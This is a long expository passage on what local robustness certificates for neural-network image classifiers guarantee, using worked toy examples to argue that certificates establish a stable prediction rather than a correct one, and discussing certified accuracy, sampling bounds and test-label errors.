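# What local robustness certificates establish about the correctness of perceptual classifications

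## What is a local robustness certificate?

A local robustness certificate guarantees that a machine-learning classifier gives the same answer for one particular input and for every other input close to it. Whoever asks for the certificate must define "close" in advance. Researchers have worked mostly on image classifiers built from neural networks. The subject grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate network change its answer.

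A classifier here is a function F that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph, which a computer represents as a list of numbers (the red, green and blue brightness values of each pixel), and the labels might include "stop sign" and "yield sign". A neural network computes a score for each label by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic, and F returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until F gives the right label on most of a large collection of examples, without anyone writing a rule for what a stop sign looks like.

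### Adversarial examples, and why testing does not settle the matter

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, traces the systematic study of the problem to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated it as a security question and showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by using minimisation to find the best small change to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

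An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that the classifier changes its label although the true class has not changed. The true class is the label the input ought to have, which in practice is the one careful human labellers give it. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) include human judgement in their formal definition, which does not require an adversary. A person and the network must agree on the label of the original input, and the person must give the altered input the same label while the network gives it a different one.

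Developers first responded with adversarial training, which teaches the network to correctly label altered inputs generated during training. This often makes the network more robust but doesn't guarantee robustness, because an attack that finds no errors may have been too weak. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They took a seemingly robust digit classifier and an image of a handwritten eight, let each pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran a standard attack for 200 steps from 10 random starting points. The network still labeled the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same set of images then found one that the network labels as a two.

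### Norms, balls and the definition

Defining the set of nearby pictures precisely requires a measure of distance. The usual method subtracts one input from the other, coordinate by coordinate, and reduces the differences to a single number, their norm. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 (strictly speaking not a norm) is the number of coordinates that changed. For example, moving a two-coordinate input from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4) is a change of 0.2 in L∞, about 0.28 in L2, 0.4 in L1 and 2 in L0.

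The epsilon-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon (ε) of x under the chosen norm. It is round in L2 and a box in L∞, because L∞ lets each coordinate change by up to ε independently of the others.

Local robustness is then a short formula. In the version that Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, use, the classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if

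for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

A certificate is a proof of this statement for a given F, x, ε and norm, or in some methods a guarantee that it holds with high probability. The statement covers every picture in the ball, and even a small ball contains far more pictures than anyone could run through the network, so a certificate has to come from reasoning about the network's arithmetic. It is called local because a proof for one photograph does not carry over to another.

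One can fix ε and ask whether the label provably stays the same within that distance of the input x, or search for a radius within which it does. Brau and colleagues call the first "verification" and the second "certification", but few authors keep the terms apart. A method for the first can also find a radius by bisection on ε. Either way, the radius is a lower bound on a quantity that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe as the distance from x to the nearest input that changes the predicted class.

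### Sound, complete and probabilistic certifiers

A certifier is a procedure that takes F, x and ε and either issues a certificate or declines. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never issues a certificate where local robustness fails. Soundness is a property of the method on paper, and rounding errors or bugs can still cause an implementation to issue false certificates. A sound certifier may also decline where local robustness holds, so a procedure that always declined would be sound but useless.

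The scoring rules of the field's annual competition show how much its community values soundness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit; a typical problem concerns a digit classifier, a single image and a value of ε. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time or returning "unknown", but it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that violates the property, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

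A complete certifier always either proves local robustness or produces an x′ in the ball with a different label. An incomplete certifier may stop without an answer, which leaves open whether the ball contains a class change. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built on the ReLU, so no known method avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case. The ReLU, the most common switching element in these networks, passes a positive number through unchanged (on) and replaces a negative one with zero (off). Within one ball, a given ReLU may be on for some inputs and off for others. An exact proof may have to treat every combination of on and off separately, and a hundred such ReLUs allow more than 10³⁰ combinations.

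Probabilistic certifiers give up a little soundness instead. They draw random samples, and their guarantee holds except with a small probability that the user sets. This is the probability that unrepresentative samples lead to a wrong certificate, not the share of inputs in the ball that might change the label.

### Bound propagation

The most direct way to cover infinitely many inputs is to replace each value in the network with a range. Gowal and colleagues describe the simplest version, interval bound propagation. It starts from the box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. For a layer that multiplies by weights and adds, the midpoint of each range passes through as an ordinary input would, and the half-width of the new range is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For a ReLU, the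 method applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. At the output, it compares the lower limit on the predicted label's score with the upper limit on each rival's score. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

One example small enough to check by hand is a network with two input coordinates, a and b, and two labels, "stop" and "yield". The score for "stop" is ReLU(2a − b), and the score for "yield" is ReLU(−a + 2b). The margin is the "stop" score minus the "yield" score, and the network returns "stop" whenever the margin is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the "stop" score is 1.0, the "yield" score is 0 and the margin is 1.0. The table shows the ranges at each stage of the network for two sizes of L∞ ball.

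| Quantity | At (0.6, 0.2) | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 2a − b | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| −a + 2b | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −1.1 to 0.7 |
| Score for "stop" | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Score for "yield" | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Margin | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.3 | −0.6 to 1.9 |

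With ε = 0.1, the margin is at least 0.6 everywhere in the box. This certifies "stop" for infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic. With ε = 0.3, the lower limit on the margin is negative, so the method gives no certificate. That is the correct result in this case, because the box contains the point (0.3, 0.5), where the "stop" score is 0.1 and the "yield" score is 0.7, so the network returns "yield".

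The method can also fail to certify an input even when the label cannot change. Suppose a different network had two hidden units, both equal to ReLU(a + b), and its margin were the first minus the second, plus 0.1. The margin would then be 0.1 at every input, so the label could never change. But interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently. With ε = 0.1 around (0.6, 0.2), each unit ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, so the lower limit on the margin is 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.3, which is too low for a certificate.

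Tighter methods keep track of how the units depend on each other, but they take longer to run. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, measured this trade-off on a network with one layer of 500 hidden units, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, with an L∞ radius of 0.1. A fast method based on linear programming certified 12.31% of the test inputs. Their own method, which tracks selected pairs of units, certified 52.31% and took about 19 seconds per image. A method that tracks all the pairs at once certified 86.15% and took nearly five and a half hours per image. An attack on the same network showed that at most 90% of the inputs were robust at this radius. Since the network was the same throughout, a low certified percentage may be due more to the certifier than to the classifier.

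The tightness of the bounds also depends on how the network is trained. Gowal and colleagues found that when developers include the interval bounds in a network's training objective, the network adapts until those crude bounds become fairly tight.

### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to every weight, and its bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing avoids both difficulties by certifying a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier and define a smoothed one: add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, run the base classifier on each noisy copy, and return the label that comes up most often. If the base classifier returns its top label with probability p_A under noise of standard deviation σ, and no other label with probability above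 p_B, then the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change of L2 size strictly less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is short for two labels. Suppose the base classifier returns "stop" on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Changing the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all base classifiers consistent with that share p, the share of "stop" falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts the position back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the formula above with p_B = 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues also proved that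 the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because beyond R some base classifier with the same probabilities would change the smoothed label.

Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them by sampling. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to put a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. Certifying each full-size photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Because the sample is finite, the procedure can certify a radius of at most a little under 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

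### Lipschitz bounds

The third approach limits how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. When the winning score leads its closest rival by a wide margin and L is small, the input has to travel some way before the rival can catch up. For the L2 norm, the theorem that Brau and colleagues present as the core of the method gives a certified radius of

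margin ÷ (L · √2).

The toy network shows both how this works and how it falls short. Its layer of weights can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 3 and a ReLU never stretches anything, so L = 3. The margin at (0.6, 0.2) is 1.0, and the certified radius is therefore 1 ÷ (3 × 1.414), about 0.236. The nearest input at which the two scores tie is (0.4, 0.4), at an L2 distance of about 0.283. The certificate is correct but covers only five sixths of the distance to the boundary. (In L∞ the same tie point lies at a distance of 0.2, which is why the box of size 0.1 passed and the box of size 0.3 did not.)

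Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on L. In an ordinary trained network, this bound is usually so large that the resulting radius is close to zero. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, typically by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal so that they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and train them for large margins. Certification then takes little computation, because running the network once gives the margin and a single division gives the radius. However, the requirement restricts the network's design. It rules out the standard attention layer, on which transformers depend, because that layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

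The winning tool at the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, accepts convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. But when Maleki and colleagues ran it in 2026 on image networks of only 170,000 to 420,000 weights, it took on average 40 seconds to two minutes per image. Lipschitz methods have been used on much larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of two billion weights on ImageNet. Such a network both correctly labelled and certified 41.2% of test photographs at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at a radius of 1.

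### How large is the ball?

Cohen and colleagues illustrate how much change an L2 radius allows. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

A faint change to the whole picture may fall outside the certified radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255. Brightening the whole image by one grey level, which a viewer would struggle to notice, moves the input by an L2 distance of √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.52. That is three times the commonly reported radius of 0.5 and more than ten times the radius of 36/255. The classifier probably keeps its label under such a change, but a certificate at radius 0.5 does not guarantee it.

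Under L∞ the result is the opposite. Brightening the whole image by one level has size 1/255, so it fits inside a ball of radius 2/255, one of the sizes Maleki's group used. Changing one colour value of one pixel by three levels puts the image outside that ball. Neither kind of ball matches what people count as a small change, and a certificate for one cannot replace a certificate for the other.

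Image resolution further complicates the comparison, because a fixed L2 radius allows a smaller average change per pixel in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images remain recognisable under heavier noise, so one can smooth them with a larger σ and obtain larger radii.

### From invariance to "safety"

Local robustness entered the verification literature under a more ambitious name, "safety". In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) set out to verify the safety of individual classification decisions, with self-driving cars as the motivating case. They had no formal definition of a correct result, a problem that is seldom as severe for ordinary software. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in order. Image classification tasks, they observed, "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense".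 Ideally the classifier would match human perception, but nobody knows how to define that formally.

They instead verified a property that has a formula. The user picks a region around an image and a family of manipulations, such as scratches or changes of camera angle or lighting. They defined a decision as "safe" if no manipulation from the family leads to a different class within the region. For simplicity, they took the region to be all the points within a set distance of the image, which makes safety nearly the same as local robustness. However, they also applied the definition to the hidden layers, working inwards layer by layer. Their tool divided the region into finitely many steps and searched it exhaustively. Under a further condition on how fine the steps are, the search was guaranteed to find a misclassification if the region contained one.

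Huang and Kwiatkowska's group model human perception as a function that assigns the correct class to every image, which the network is supposed to approximate. The search cannot evaluate this function. The function enters the scheme only through an explicit assumption that a human observer would put every image in the region into the same class as the original. The verifier does not check this assumption, so the user has to judge whether it holds for a given region.

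## Does a certificate by itself show that the output is right?

A certificate does not by itself show that the output is right, because the definition of local robustness compares the classifier's outputs with one another, not with the true class. A wrong label that stays the same throughout the ball satisfies the definition just as well as a right one. The simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label, which is locally robust at every input, including those it misclassifies.

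### A classifier that always answers "dog"

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every picture. No change to the picture can alter this label, so the classifier is locally robust at every input, for every ε and under every norm. All the main kinds of certifier would confirm this. If "dog" has a fixed score of 1 and every other label a score of 0, interval arithmetic gives a margin of exactly 1 for a box of any size. The Lipschitz constant is zero, so the certified radius has no upper limit. Under randomized smoothing, every noisy copy gets the same label, and the radius is as large as the number of samples allows. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier would be certified on every picture and mislabel nine out of ten.

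Cullen and colleagues give a partly random version, a classifier that favours the same class at every input with a fixed expectation of 0.75. With two labels and noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a radius of about 0.34 at every input. That is an ordinary size for a certificate, and a reader could not tell from any single certificate that the classifier ignores the picture.

Zhao's group wanted to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They conclude that evidence of robustness cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless it concerns the true label. Brief testing would expose a constant classifier, but a similar argument applies to any classifier, however good.

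### Swapping the labels

Suppose F has a certificate at x for some ε. Let g be any rule that replaces labels with labels, such as "write 'yield' for 'stop' and 'stop' for 'yield'", and let g(F) be the classifier that runs F and then applies g. Then:

1. F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the epsilon-ball around x, because F has a certificate there.
2. If two labels are the same, g turns them into the same label, so g(F(x′)) = g(F(x)) for every x′ in the ball.
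3. So g(F) is also locally robust at x, for the same ε.

The derivation uses no premise about pictures, training or accuracy. If g turns every label into "dog", g(F) is the constant classifier. If g only shuffles the labels, a second shuffle can undo it, so g(F) is robust at exactly the same inputs and radii as F.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the swap exchanges the names of the two scores. At (0.6, 0.2) the network now returns "yield" instead of "stop", with the same margin of 1.0. For the box of size 0.1 the margin still runs from 0.6 to 1.3, and the Lipschitz radius is still 0.236. Every certificate still holds, but all the answers that were right are now wrong. With more than two labels, moving each label one place down the list has the same effect. A network that was right on 95% of pictures would then be right on at most 5%, and all its certificates would still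 hold.

So a certificate alone cannot show that the output is correct. If the certificate at x proved F(x) right, the same reasoning would prove g(F(x)) right too. But the two labels differ, and the input has only one true class.

A programmer could make this swap by accident, by loading the list of class names in the wrong order. To catch the mistake, somebody has to compare the network's outputs with pictures whose class is already known. Measuring any statistical link between certificates and correctness also requires labelled data, because the link depends on the particular network. A trained network may well have its widest margins on the inputs it gets right, but after the swap it would have them on the inputs it gets wrong.

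The swap holds the certificates fixed and changes the accuracy. An experiment in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) holds accuracy nearly fixed while the number of certificates varies. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST digits, changing only the random seed and stopping each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to five minutes per image to certify 100 test images for each network. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. Some of that spread may reflect how hard each network was to verify within the time limit. Even so, networks with almost equal accuracy can differ widely in how many of their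 classifications the verifier certifies.

### What the radius measures

Real errors are usually less systematic than a swap, and a network typically misclassifies only a few pictures. Cullen and colleagues cover this case in their Theorem 1, which states that a certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to the correct class or an incorrect one. They add that the certificate therefore does not reveal whether someone has tampered with x, which matters once a system is in service.

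The theorem shows that a wrong answer can be certified, and the constant classifier is enough to support it. It doesn't establish how often this happens. Its main use is to correct the common description of the certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen's group point out that the radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the predicted class. That input can be an adversarial example only if the classifier was right about x. Even then it may not be one, because its true class may have changed too. Cullen's group note that the usual description fits the setting of many academic papers, where the experimenter knows the true class of every test input.

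The two-input network can have a valid certificate for a wrong output. Suppose the point (0.3, 0.5) is a picture of a stop sign. The original network, with its labels in the right order, wrongly returns "yield" there, with a margin of 0.6. The Lipschitz certificate has a radius of 0.6 ÷ (3 × 1.414), or about 0.141. This is exactly the distance to the nearest tie, at (0.4, 0.4), and just beyond the tie the network returns "stop". The certificate is valid and as large as possible, and it guarantees that no change to the picture smaller than this radius will correct the mistake.

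### Two statements that look alike

Papers on certification use two different formulas, often under the same name:

- F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball.
- F(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball, where y is a label that someone has supplied from outside.

The first is local robustness. When y is the true label, Zhao and colleagues call the second "astuteness", a term they take from Yang and colleagues.

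Astuteness requires F(x) = y, because the centre x is in the ball. Conversely, if F(x) = y and F is locally robust at x, then F returns y throughout the ball. Astuteness is therefore local robustness plus a check that the output at the centre matches the label. The certifier does the hard part, which is proving local robustness over infinitely many inputs. But everything astuteness adds about correctness comes from the check, which the certifier cannot make without the label y. Relabelling preserves local robustness but removes astuteness, because it changes the output from y to a different label, g(y).

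*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the usual certified radius for the L2 norm, margin ÷ (L · √2), by a factor that is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not. The table shows the radius with and without this factor for the two-input network, assuming that both inputs are pictures of stop signs.

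| Network and input | Output | Radius without the label | Radius with the label "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.2) | stop | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Swapped, (0.6, 0.2) | yield | 0.236 | 0 |
| Original, (0.3, 0.5) | yield | 0.141 | 0 |
| Swapped, (0.3, 0.5) | stop | 0.141 | 0.141 |

There are good reasons to keep the true label out of the definition of robustness. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, examine training methods that penalize a lack of robustness as well as wrong answers. If the robustness penalty uses the true label, it also penalizes a network that is perfectly robust around an input but misclassifies it, so the developer can no longer control the balance between accuracy and robustness. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the network's outputs for nearby inputs with its current output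 for the original input.

Even astuteness does not guarantee that every output in the ball is right, because y is the label of the centre and other points may have a different true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of a successful attack by whether they compare the output at the altered input x′ with the output at x, the true class of x, or the true class of x′. Only the last definition guarantees that the output at x′ is a mistake. The three coincide if the classifier is right about the original inputs and small changes never alter the true class, but Diochnos et al. stress that neither condition holds in general. Researchers typically cannot measure robustness in the third sense because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, they usually have no labels for altered inputs.

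### Does everyone in the field already know this?

Specialists may reply that this is elementary, and Cullen and colleagues concede that their point "may appear obvious". Brau and colleagues state explicitly in their tutorial that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that a network that is confidently wrong at x remains so throughout the neighbourhood. They add that certifying correctness would require access to the true class while the system is running, and that no current approach comes close to that. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) gives "stability" as another name for local robustness, a term unlikely to be mistaken for correctness.

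Other recent papers are worded less carefully, and the label swap is a quick way to check them. The certificate is still true after the swap, so a description of what it guarantees should be too. "The network will not change its output" meets this standard. Le and Cao define local robustness this way, but they go on to explain that safety-critical tasks need verification for "some level of assurance that the model will not fail", which does not meet it. The difference matters for one of their datasets, in which networks detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Le and Cao stopped training at 84% accuracy, so up to about one in six test pictures gets the wrong label before anyone alters it. Under their definition, a network that keeps the wrong label when such a picture is slightly altered is robust.

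Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also define a certificate by an unchanged prediction. They write that when an input has one, "we can safely use the prediction". Elsewhere they limit this claim to a stated threat model, the set of changes an attacker can make. The limited claim is defensible because the attacker has not changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For randomized smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, they report a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08%. If certified accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of inputs both certified and correctly labelled, then about one in five certified answers was wrong.

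The paper proposes a substitute for smoothing certificates that needs less computation and has a limit on its "false-approval rate". An approval counts as false only if the prediction has flipped, so approving a stable wrong answer is not an error by this measure. Because the true class plays no part in the measure, calibrating the method doesn't require labelled pictures.

Sometimes the ambiguity is in the notation. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that lets the owner of a network and the owner of a picture compute a certificate together without showing each other their data. The letter y first stands for the class the network predicts, then for the class of an input it has classified correctly, and finally for the "true label", which the picture's owner supplies. If the network misclassifies the picture,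 the predicted class and the true label differ. The protocol could then certify the mistake if y is the predicted class, but not if y is the true label, provided it checks y against the label the network returned.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses "local robustness" for the formula with the supplied label. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) does the same, and also describes formal verification as a proof that the network "behaves correctly" for every input in a region. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines local robustness without the label and calls it a "safety property". Because the term can refer to either formula, readers have to check each paper's definition.

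These papers are a small sample, and none of them makes a mathematical error on this point. The specialists' reply is probably right about what researchers know, but not about how they write. Some of the looseness comes from software verification, where "correct" means that a program meets its specification. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) uses the word in this sense when it calls local robustness "a key correctness property", and the classifier that always answers "dog" is also correct in this sense. Cullen and colleagues worry that people without a technical background may overestimate what such guarantees establish.

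## What does certified accuracy add, and where does the correctness come from?

Certified accuracy adds a check against recorded labels to the robustness certificate. Researchers run the classifier and the certifier on a test set of pictures that the network did not train on and whose classes people have recorded. Certified accuracy is the share of these pictures for which the classifier's output matches the recorded label and the certifier proves local robustness for the chosen ε.

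Mangal and colleagues, who call it verified robust accuracy, define it in two ways. For a test set of n inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

(number of inputs with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and a certificate at xᵢ) ÷ n.

Certified accuracy on a test set is the fraction of its inputs for which the classifier F outputs the recorded label and the input receives a certificate. For a distribution D, which describes the inputs a task supplies and how often each kind occurs, certified accuracy is the probability that an input x drawn from D receives a certificate and has F(x) = F*(x), where F* gives every input its true class. Anyone with a test set can compute the fraction, but researchers can only estimate the probability, which is what matters for new pictures. The estimate may be off because the test set is a finite sample and some recorded labels are not the true class.

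Some definitions of certified accuracy leave out the check against the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes it as the proportion of images for which a verifier proves robustness, but the paper's formula includes the check, since it requires the network to return the true label throughout the ball.

The check exposes both of the failures in the previous section. With ten equally common classes, the classifier that always outputs "dog" has a certified accuracy of 10%. Swapping the labels of a network with 60% certified accuracy lowers that figure to at most 40%, because every prediction that counted toward the 60% is now wrong.

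Certified accuracy still doesn't measure how often a certified answer is right. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the certifier succeeds on 600 of those 800. The network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered pictures) is 80% and its certified accuracy is 60%. Some, all or none of the 200 misclassified pictures may also have certificates, so anywhere from 75% to 100% of the certified answers could be right. Finding the exact share requires the number of certified mistakes, which can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures.

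### A lower bound on accuracy under disturbance

Theorem 5.3 of Mangal and colleagues uses certified accuracy to bound a network's accuracy on altered inputs. An adversary sees each input x drawn from D and adds a disturbance δ of size at most ε. The adversary may choose δ differently for every input, and may choose at random. Whatever the adversary does, the accuracy of F on the resulting distribution D′ is at least the certified accuracy of F on D. The network with a certified accuracy of 60% would therefore still be right on at least 60% of altered pictures. The disturbance need not be malicious, so the bound also covers sensor noise that stays within ε.

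The theorem has two premises about the true classes. First, any two inputs that D can produce are at least 2ε apart if their true classes differ. Second, the true class is constant in the ε-ball around every input that D can produce (label constancy). The table gives the proof line by line, with the expectations written as probabilities.

| Line | Quantity | Why the step holds | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
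| 1 | Accuracy on D′ = probability that F(z) = F*(z), for z drawn from D′ | Definition of accuracy | True classes |
| 2 | = probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), for x drawn from D | Each z is some x plus the adversary's δ | Nothing new |
| 3 | = probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x) | The true class at x + δ is the same as at x | Label constancy |
| 4 | ≥ probability that F(x + d) = F*(x) for every d of size at most ε | Whatever holds for every disturbance holds for the adversary's choice | Nothing new |
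| 5 | ≥ probability that F(x) = F*(x) and x has a certificate | F(x + d) = F(x) = F*(x) throughout the ball | The certificate and the label |

The quantity in the last line is the certified accuracy on D. That step, which Mangal's group state without comment, uses the certificate. It combines F(x + d) = F(x), which follows from the certificate if the certifier is sound, with F(x) = F*(x), which comes from the label.

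So the network's answer is checked against a label only for the picture at the centre of each ball. If the correct label is the same throughout the ball, that answer is also right for the altered pictures around the centre, and the certificate guarantees that the network gives it for all of them.

The theorem is printed with a strict inequality, which should be "at most" because the proof establishes only that. The two sides can be equal, as the "dog" classifier shows. Its certified accuracy is the share of dogs in D, and under label constancy its accuracy on any D′ is the same share.

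The premise about distance is also redundant, because label constancy implies that inputs with different true classes are more than 2ε apart. If they were 2ε apart or closer, the point halfway between them would lie in both balls, and constancy would give it two classes. The proof never uses the distance separately. Distance doesn't imply constancy, however, because a gap between the inputs that D produces does not determine the true class of the altered pictures in between. The theorem therefore depends on label constancy, which Mangal's group consider a mild assumption and which the next section examines.

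An attack gives the corresponding upper bound, since each success proves that the network fails on that picture. Melis and colleagues report both bounds for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With an L∞ radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 65.08% of the test pictures as correct throughout the ball, and the network still classified 68.39% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. If label constancy holds, the network's accuracy on the test set under the worst possible disturbances within that radius lies between these two figures.

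They had trained this network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The teacher was more accurate on unaltered pictures (88.67% against 79.21%) and under AutoAttack (72.41%). But the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at approximately zero. Although the teacher may well be more robust, a developer who chooses the network trained to imitate it gives up nine points of clean accuracy in exchange for a provable lower bound on robust accuracy.

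### From the test set to new pictures

The theorem is about the certified accuracy on D, while the measured figure comes from a sample. Mangal and colleagues name Hoeffding's inequality as one way to get from one to the other. If the n test pictures are independent draws from D, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives a margin of

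t = √(ln 20 ÷ 2n).

Subtracting the margin from the measured figure gives a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence.

| Test pictures | Margin, in percentage points | Lower limit if the measured figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 47.8% |
| 500 | 5.5 | 54.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 58.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 59.5% |

Certificates do not shrink this margin, because the infinitely many pictures in a certified ball are not independent draws from D. A certified picture counts as one sample, like any other picture.

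The calculation also assumes that the developers fixed the network before they looked at the test set. Tuning on the test set breaks this assumption. It means trying many training settings, such as learning rates, and keeping those that score best on the same pictures used to report results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes this as seemingly common practice in the field. If a developer trained 300 networks with settings chosen in advance and reported the best, the margin for 10,000 pictures would grow from 1.2 to 2.1 points. If each new setting depended on earlier test scores, as it does in automated searches, even a margin of 2.1 points would not be enough.

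The study also tuned on the test set so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a fifth of the training pictures for tuning instead. Every set of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy was worse than the one found using the test set. The study concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overstated performance. Some of the gap may arise because setting pictures aside can leave the network with fewer to learn from, but tuning on the test set would be expected to produce a gap in this direction.

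Very low error rates are harder to establish. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, n independent inputs would all pass with probability (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about three million. The developer would therefore need about three million labelled inputs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. Hoeffding's inequality, which takes no account of how rare the failures are, would require 1.5 trillion. A perfect score on 10,000 pictures shows, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000.

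Present networks do not reach perfect certified accuracy even on MNIST digits, the easiest benchmark. The best result that Melis and colleagues list is 98.53%, at an L∞ radius of 0.1, so about 15 in every 1,000 digits fail. For each of these, the network either gave the wrong answer or gave the right one without a certificate.

The sums also treat D as fixed, so they don't cover a camera used in different conditions after the test. A later section discusses that case.

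### When the recorded label is wrong

A test for one failure in a million needs labels that are wrong less often than that, and labels in standard test sets are wrong far more often. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. They first used a statistical method to flag examples whose recorded labels looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions. For most of the datasets, they then showed every flagged example to five crowd workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

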